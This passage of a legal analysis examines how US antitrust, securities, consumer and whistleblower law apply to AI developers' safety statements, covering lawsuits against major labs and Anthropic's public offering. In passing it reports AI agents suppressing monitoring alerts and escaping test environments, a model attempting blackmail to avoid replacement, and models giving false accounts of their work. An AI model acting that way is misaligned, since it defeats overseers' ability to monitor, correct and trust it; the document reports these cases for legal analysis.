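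In some of these cases, a California statute lets a judge dismiss a weak suit over speech on a public issue early, and then usually requires the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. It doesn't apply to suits by the attorney general, or to most suits over what a company tells customers about its own or a competitor's products.

### Suits over leaders' warnings

In two lawsuits from the autumn of 2026, the plaintiffs rely on AI executives' statements about danger and do not have to show that any of those statements were false.

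On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs rely mainly on an essay of 12 September in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement between competitors that made their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies.

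Federal antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. Four executives' public praise for an idea is weak evidence of one, because rivals can hold the same opinion without promising each other anything. Public remarks can still create legal risk. In 2010 the FTC charged U-Haul, the truck rental company, with inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly because of what its chief executive had said on a call with investors.

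The companies' best constitutional defence is probably the First Amendment right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had jointly run a misleading publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because competitors may join in asking the government for a law, even one that damages their rivals.

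The defence covers asking the government to change the law, but not restraining trade to bring about that change. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted a change in the law, but their boycott directly restrained trade. AI companies would face the same problem if they together stopped training new models until Congress acted.

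The plaintiffs seem to have drafted their complaint with this defence in mind. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for them, which is close to a clear example of petitioning the government. Altman's reply is harder to defend because he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. But he was talking about starting safety work, and it would take much more to prove an agreement to slow down.

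The other suit seeks nearly the opposite. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want an order preventing the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They claim that the companies' development of AI is itself an unfair business practice and a public nuisance.

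The nonprofit plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. They also cite Anthropic's statement to securities regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

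The right to petition protects the defendants less here, because the nonprofits object to the companies' products rather than their requests to the government. The companies are more likely to question whether a judge should halt an industry and whether these plaintiffs have lost anything. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. Their argument is strengthened by a 2023 case in which a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna and the California Supreme Court accepted such costs as lost money.

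### The invented system card

SB 53 covers the count of 12 false accounts in 400 test runs only if the count is part of a statement about catastrophic risk, for instance as evidence that the model might escape control. If the true number was 40 and the developer made an honest, reasonable mistake, the exception protects it from liability under SB 53. If the count is only about everyday reliability, SB 53 does not apply, but if the card is commercial speech, the state can sue under the stricter Unfair Competition Law without proving fault.

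SB 53 clearly covers a developer's statement that "we judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low." The statement could be misleading if the developer did not believe it or had not done the work that such a judgment implies. Criticism from outside evaluators such as METR would help the state argue that the judgment was unreasonable, but experts may reasonably disagree.

A developer that breaks a promise about its safeguards faces the most direct liability. If the promise is in a large developer's framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the breach without proving that anyone was deceived. Consumer-protection law may also apply if buyers would have cared about the safeguards.

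SB 53 does not cover the claim "our most reliable model yet". A developer sued over that claim might call it puffery, meaning a boast too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. This defence would work better for "a wonderfully reliable model", because a claim to be more reliable than earlier models can be checked by comparing test results.

Consumer law does not apply to a developer's view that governments should require outside testing. If several rivals published that view on the same day, a plaintiff might cite this as evidence of an agreement between them, but the right to petition should protect them.

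### Does liability make silence safer?

OpenAI's experience could teach company lawyers the unwelcome lesson that a developer gives a state less to quote in a lawsuit if it never looks for safety problems or never writes about them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. Two months later California sued, using evidence that included the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's reports that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging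 Face Hack*, 2026).

One reply is that staying silent often doesn't work. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Reuters reports that AI companies admitted some other breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. As part of its case against OpenAI, California also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators.

The state calls the reassurances about monitoring and secure test environments misleading, and the admissions are evidence that those reassurances were wrong. A developer that had described its monitoring as incomplete from the start would have a much better defence to the deception claim. This would help it less against the nuisance claim, which does not depend on a false statement, and the admission might even help the state there.

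The remaining reply is that the law can require a minimum level of disclosure. Anthropic made this argument in a letter supporting SB 53, warning that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and disclose less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter.

These replies are good arguments against complete silence, but they are less convincing against vaguer disclosure, in which a developer replaces figures with adjectives and drops its more specific promises. SB 53 would do little to stop this, because most of a system card's content is voluntary and the act requires only summaries of the risk assessments.

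## How does securities law treat safety statements?

A company that sells shares to the public has less room to be vague. It must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, describing the main risks of investing in it. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to the Associated Press, it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record.

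Anthropic published a long risk report in August, and METR reviewed two parts of it in the weeks before the sale. Investors could therefore compare what the company told them with what it had told everyone else. Securities law can apply to all of these statements, including those a company wrote for another audience.

### Is a system card a statement to investors?

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud, applies to false statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. A system card describes a model and is not addressed to investors. The Second Circuit considered a similar problem in *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998). Carter-Wallace sold an epilepsy drug, Felbatol, and advertised it in medical journals. In August 1994, after some patients had developed a severe blood disorder, the company and the Food and Drug Administration urged doctors to take most patients off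 the drug. Investors sued, saying the advertisements had misrepresented its safety.

The trial judge threw out that claim because the advertisements were aimed at doctors. The appeals court reinstated it, reasoning that stock analysts may well read technical advertisements in specialist journals. The investors could meet the requirement by proving that market professionals had used these advertisements to value the company. The investors lost the case two years later because the early reports of illness did not show that Carter-Wallace had known of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

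Analysts have at least as much reason to read a system card. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) notes that AI companies' valuations can change with each model release. Some cards also contain figures about the business itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) points out that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research at least 1.5 times. An investor with no interest in safety would still want to know that.

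### What an investor has to prove

Suppose a developer with publicly traded shares reports 12 false accounts in 400 test runs, as in the invented card, when its engineers had counted 40. An investor buys at $100 a share. A month later an outside evaluator publishes the true figure and the price falls to $90. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor must prove six things:

1. The developer made a false or misleading statement about something material. It reported 3% instead of 10%, and the difference has to matter to investors.
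2. It intended to deceive, or was extremely reckless. Lawyers call this scienter. The investor must set out evidence of it at the start, at least as convincing as any innocent explanation, such as a faulty test configuration.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security, as in *Carter-Wallace*.
4. The investor relied on the statement. Few shareholders read system cards, but courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so anyone who relies on the price relies indirectly on the card.
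5. The investor lost money, here $10 a share.
6. The false statement caused the loss. If all AI shares fell 4% that day, only about $6 of the $10 counts.

Only people who bought or sold can sue. Someone who kept shares because of a reassuring system card cannot.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher, but it covers only the registration statement. The buyer must trace the shares to that statement and show that it contained a material falsehood when it took effect. A material omission also counts if the law required the missing fact or the statement was misleading without it. The buyer need not prove intent, and usually need not prove reliance or the cause of the loss. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, though it can try to prove that the buyer knew the truth or that something else drove the price down. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may be liable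 too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

Damages under section 11 depend on the offering price, which was $83. If Anthropic's shares had fallen to $75 and every buyer had a valid claim, the company would have owed at most $8 on each of 980 million shares, or about $7.8 billion. Buyers whose shares are worth more than $83 have no loss they can recover under section 11. Fortune reported that the price dipped below $83 within a week of the listing but was about 45% above it on 4 December.

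A developer's liability for an incorrect number therefore depends heavily on where it publishes the number. An honest error in a system card is not fraud under Rule 10b-5, but if the developer repeats the error in its registration statement, buyers of the securities can recover without proving fault.

### When does a safety problem matter to investors?

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test is hard to apply to events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic had denied three times that it was discussing a merger when it was. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh both the probability of such an event and its likely magnitude for the company.

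Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its tests suggest a 10% chance that it will have to withdraw its main model within a year, which would cost it $30 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, or 3% of the company's value, and investors would surely want to know. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $30 million, or 0.03%, and the same problem would probably not be material. *Basic* does not require judges to make this calculation, and SEC staff warned in 1999 against assuming that any misstatement below 5% is unimportant.

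The method handles catastrophes badly. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the developer's model causes $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. The expected damage to the world is $5 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if the shares are worth $100 billion, their expected loss is $500 million, a tenth as much. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

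A safety problem can also be good news for shareholders. The investors who sued Basic had sold their shares for too little because they believed its denials. If a developer understates how much AI is speeding up its research, it falsely reassures people worried about safety, and shareholders who sell may get too low a price.

As in consumer law, puffery such as "we are committed to safety" usually does not count as material, but a safety statistic can. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia in April 2010, investors accused the company of having published misleadingly low injury rates. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and Massey's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

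### Opinions, half-truths and silence

Much of a risk report is opinion. The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued the company over payments from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

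An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says "we judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low" similarly implies that someone competent assessed that risk.

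A company does not have to disclose every doubt. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit rejected claims that Sanofi had been too optimistic about getting a drug approved, even though American regulators had privately criticised the design of its trials. The court thought sophisticated investors would expect regulators and companies to argue during the approval process. An AI developer could make a similar argument for not disclosing an outside evaluator's criticism, but the argument would be weaker if the evaluator had seen the evidence and rejected the developer's conclusion outright.

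Staff may disagree with the company too. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at over 10%. *Omnicare* suggests that one dissenting junior lawyer would not make a company's legal opinion misleading, but Hubinger is senior, so his dissent may matter more. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic told investors that people inside the company had raised concerns about existential risk, and it did not present its staff as unanimous.

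Under securities law, saying nothing about a risk generally carries less legal risk for a company than telling a half-truth about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil, and new shipping rules were about to reduce demand for it. The company did not discuss the rules, and investors sued after its shares fell 41%. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a half-truth to a child who has eaten a whole cake telling his parents he had dessert.

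If a listed developer says nothing about deception tests, investors have no claim under that part of the rule. A developer that says "we test our models for deception" but leaves out the bad results may have told a half-truth. Under section 11, investors can have a claim over the omission of a required fact even without a half-truth.

### Warning about something that has already happened

In the risk factors section of their securities filings, companies usually warn that an event such as a breach "could" harm their business. This wording becomes a problem if the breach has already occurred.

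In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of about half a million people. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators. The next two quarterly reports from Alphabet, Google's parent, said its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures only as a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investors had a plausible claim, even though Google had already fixed the flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

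The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that third parties could misuse users' data when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The misuse didn't damage Facebook's business until the press publicized it later, but the court held that the warning could still mislead because the misuse itself had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case and heard argument, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. Some other courts are more lenient because they think readers understand risk factors to be about the future.

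Anthropic's filing had many sentences of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that the company warned of "unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviours" in future models, including behaviour resembling blackmail, but did not say that Claude currently acted this way. However, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had described a test in which the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it.

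If an investor complained about the word "could", Anthropic would have two answers that Alphabet did not. Anthropic had published the result itself, so it would be hard to show that it concealed it. The test was also a fictional scenario that left the model few options, so Anthropic could argue that the risk had not occurred. The second answer would not help with a real incident, such as an agent's escape from a test environment. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

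Small differences in wording can matter here. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic admitted that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the October filing's statement that such capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

### Promises and forecasts

Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995 because companies feared lawsuits whenever a forecast failed. It covers financial projections and plans for future operations and products, so it can cover a promise about safeguards. The safe harbor protects a company that labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects a company that gives no warnings, unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was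 false.

The safe harbor for forward-looking statements is generous, but it applies only in private lawsuits, so the SEC can still sue. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore could not use it for the offering, though it can for later promises. A developer that has never sold shares publicly cannot use it and must rely on an older, judge-made rule that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

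The safe harbor does not protect statements of present fact implied by a promise. "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards" implies that the safeguards exist or that the company is working on them. If neither is true, the developer has misstated a present fact.

### What a company may publish before it sells shares

A company preparing an offering must also avoid promoting its shares too early. Before it publicly files a registration statement, it generally may not offer them. Between filing and the start of sales, it may make written offers only through an approved form of prospectus. The SEC reads "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Buyers can demand their money back if the company breaks these rules.

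Anthropic's first announcement was stiff because of these rules. When Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, it said only that it proposed to sell common stock, had not set the number or price, and was not making an offer. It cited Rule 135, which permits short notices of this kind.

Anthropic could hardly stop releasing models for five months. Rule 169 lets a company that has not yet sold shares publicly keep publishing factual business information, including information about its products, on these conditions:

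- It has regularly published the same type of information before.
- The timing, manner and form are consistent with its past practice.
- The same employees or agents who usually supply the information supply it now, for people such as customers and suppliers rather than for investors.
- It contains no forward-looking information and nothing about the offering.

The factual parts of a system card fit Rule 169 well, because a count of test failures is information about a product and Anthropic had published cards with its models for years. A risk judgment is harder to call factual. The rule excludes forward-looking information, so it does not cover promises about safeguards or forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. A developer that invented a new kind of safety document a week before its offering would also have no past practice of publishing it.

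A card that falls outside Rule 169 is illegal only if it amounts to an offer, and a report about failures is unlikely to be one. Another rule protects communications made more than 30 days before filing if they do not mention the offering. Amodei's essay of 12 September and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released about ten days later, both came more than 30 days before the public filing of 26 October. But the company must take reasonable steps to prevent further distribution during those 30 days, which is awkward for documents that stay on its website.

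Google faced a similar problem in August 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders days before the company's listing. Google put the interview in its registration statement, which gave every investor the same information but also made the founders' remarks subject to section 11.

### Anthropic's research threshold

The filing and Anthropic's safety publications overlapped most clearly on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than, say, more computing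 power. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely by the time it reaches the threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

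METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then. METR had already criticised the same section of the February report.

On the same day, METR estimated the current pace in a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions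 made METR's work harder to check but defended them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic changed its registration statement over the same days. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reports that in the first week of November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it had already done so. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

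The phrase "may imminently meet" raises the question from *Alphabet* of whether a company has described a past event as a future one. The answer depends on the policy's words "observe or expect", because a company can come to expect a doubling gradually, with no obvious date on which the event occurs. Under Section 11, a court would assess the version in effect when sales began. That version came after the amendment, so nobody had bought shares in the offering based on the earlier wording.

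Rule 10b-5 could reach the August sentence if anyone traded Anthropic's privately held shares because of it. The company's private view that its estimate was probably too high supports "not yet by a factor of 2", but its admission that the factor might exceed two counts against it. Under *Omnicare*, the issue would be whether omitting that admission conflicted with what a reasonable reader would assume about the estimate. By the time of the public offering, anyone could read METR's criticism but not the redacted evidence.

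The filing and the risk report also overlapped on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. That reasoning matters more to shareholders than to customers, because shareholders are buying a stake in models that do not exist yet.

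Anthropic gave investors a related warning in the September draft, calling its models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main text of 261 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. After reading the October filing, thezvi still thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger and treating most alignment problems as routine.

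Anthropic's filing was less ambitious about slowing down than a reader of Amodei's essay might have hoped. According to thezvi, the company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it, but treated Amodei's other proposals as steps the whole industry would have to take. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. This is consistent with Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, but investors had little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

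### Enforcement over false AI claims

The SEC's early AI cases concerned companies that exaggerated how much AI they used. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did the work by hand. Nate was a private company, so developers without a stock-market listing can also face securities cases.

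Investors have also sued over delayed AI products. In June 2025, Apple shareholders accused the company of overstating how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri. These cases depend on whether a product exists or works, which a court can establish. A case over an estimate of catastrophic risk would probably depend on what the company knew and believed, and the best evidence might come from employees, whom the SEC can reward for reporting.

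### Why the First Amendment rarely comes up

A developer accused of misleading investors could argue that its statements deserve full constitutional protection because AI safety is a matter of public concern, but such arguments have had little success in securities cases. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court listed exchanges of information about securities among the kinds of communication that the government may regulate without violating the First Amendment. Ten years later, the D.C. Circuit said that securities regulation involves a different balance of concerns from ordinary limits on speech.

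The Constitution does not protect fraud, and Rule 10b-5 requires something close to the level of fault that *New York Times v. Sullivan* demands in libel cases brought by public officials. Full constitutional protection for a risk report would therefore do little for a developer that knowingly lied in it. Section 11 is different because it makes a company liable even for honest mistakes. Courts accept this because the company is asking investors for money, knows far more than they do, and chose to sell to the public.

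The exceptions concern laws that use securities filings for purposes other than protecting investors. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule's aim was humanitarian and had little to do with investors, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not make companies describe their own products as not "conflict free". An SEC rule that made developers publish their estimates of catastrophic risk for the public's benefit might face the same objection. The SEC would have a stronger case if it required the estimates because investors needed them, much as California had when the Ninth Circuit upheld its rule on companies' direct emissions.

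Securities law gives no special protection to a false statement about AI safety. Liability depends on whether the statement is a fact, an opinion or a forecast, what the company knew, and whether it was selling shares to the public for the first time.

### The five sentences

The table applies these rules to the invented card, first as a document published by a developer whose shares already trade, then as text copied into the registration statement for an initial public offering.

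| Sentence | In the card of a listed developer | In the registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| "In 12 of 400 test runs the model gave a false account of its work." | A fact. If it is wrong and material, the developer is liable only if it knew or was extremely reckless. | The developer is liable for a material error even if it was honest. |
| "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low." | An opinion. It can mislead if the developer did not hold it, or hid facts that undermine its basis. | The same test, but the buyer does not have to prove intent. |
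| "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards." | A forward-looking promise that the safe harbor can cover. | No safe harbor. Specific warnings may still help. |
| "This is our most reliable model yet." | Probably a checkable comparison, though the developer could call it puffery. | The same, but an honest mistake is no defence. |
| "Governments should require outside testing." | A policy opinion that is unlikely to be material. | The same, unless investors would expect the policy to affect the business. |

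If the previous model gave false accounts in 6 of 400 runs and the new one did so in 12 of 400, calling the new one "our most reliable model yet" may be a half-truth even though both counts are accurate. The developer could answer that the new model is better at other things, but would have to explain why it did not say so.

The policy view could expose the developer to a securities claim if the developer did not mean it. For example, it might tell investors that it supports compulsory testing while lobbying against every bill that would require it. A shareholder would have to show that the developer was insincere and that its view mattered to investors. The view might matter to investors who bought shares because they expected testing rules to keep out smaller rivals.

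## Whom does whistleblower law protect?

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but not companies that publish bad news about their own models. A developer whose system card admits that its model misreports its work is not legally a whistleblower. Under the SEC's whistleblower rules, only an individual can be one. If officials punish the developer for the disclosure, it has to rely on the First Amendment, as Anthropic did.

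Whistleblower laws still matter to safety publications, because a prosecutor or shareholder can rarely tell that a developer counted 40 false accounts in its tests but published only 12. The engineer who counted them knows, but needs a law that makes reporting it a protected disclosure, meaning that the employer may not lawfully punish the engineer for it.

### California's two protections

California's SB 53 added a chapter on employees of AI developers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter supplements section 1102.5, which protects employees in every industry.

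| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | Any employee |
| What they may report | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
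| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or another employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| What they must believe | They need reasonable cause to believe the report | The same |

SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Employees outside the covered group are still protected if they report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of any statute.

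Nobody yet knows how many people California's SB 53 protects. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, the law could cover everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A court might instead limit coverage to a developer's safety team. Contractors are not covered under either reading. The bill originally included them, but amendments in September 2025 removed them, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025).

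The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This part of the act therefore does not protect an employee who thinks a model could help somebody poison 40 people, or one who thinks a chatbot's medical advice will kill hundreds of patients in separate incidents.

San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the act protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. That reading seems too narrow, because the act's list of harmful incidents determines which employees it covers, and those employees may report a foreseeable risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was big enough. Reasonable cause is a lower standard, but it may not reassure an employee deciding whether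 to risk a career.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The developer must send the person who used it monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, an honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly, lose anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the developer retaliates. The act does not forbid a company from trying to identify the sender, who may be easy to guess if only a few people can use the channel.

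An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

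California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum fine for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises SB 53 for omitting compensatory and punitive damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, so employees may be able to recover damages that way.

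New York protects AI employees through its general whistleblower law rather than a separate one. That law covers a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of casualties, and protects independent contractors as well as employees. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for workers at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

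### Federal law and fraud

Congress has not passed a general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal protections for private-sector workers usually cover reports of a particular kind of wrongdoing, and generally don't cover warnings about AI safety. The protections for reporting securities fraud are the most likely to help an AI developer's employees.

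The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic's staff have had this protection since the company listed its shares in November. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects people who report substantial dangers to public health, but the act covers only reports of fraud and securities violations.

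*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made these claims easier to prove. Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that they were independent and expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports in their favour, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. He won a jury verdict, but an appeals court overturned it because he had not had to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee has to show only that whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal, and the burden then shifts to the employer, as it does in California. In 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because of how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

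Even this standard can be hard to meet when the employer gives another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who suffers retaliation can go straight to federal court and recover double back pay, and the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth over $1 million. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, was dismissed after reporting suspected securities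 violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, so he had no claim under Dodd-Frank, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. An employee who reports a problem to the company first therefore has less protection until they go to the SEC.

Two federal statutes, one for defence contractors and one for most other federal contractors, protect employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no fraud is involved. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing the contract or a manager who can investigate. Several AI developers sell to the federal government, so their employees may already be protected when they report lawful but dangerous conduct. It is less clear whether a danger unconnected with the government's contract would count, and neither statute lists state attorneys general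 among the permitted recipients.

### Agreements to keep quiet

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade employees to reveal that they had signed it. OpenAI dropped the demand after the press reported it.

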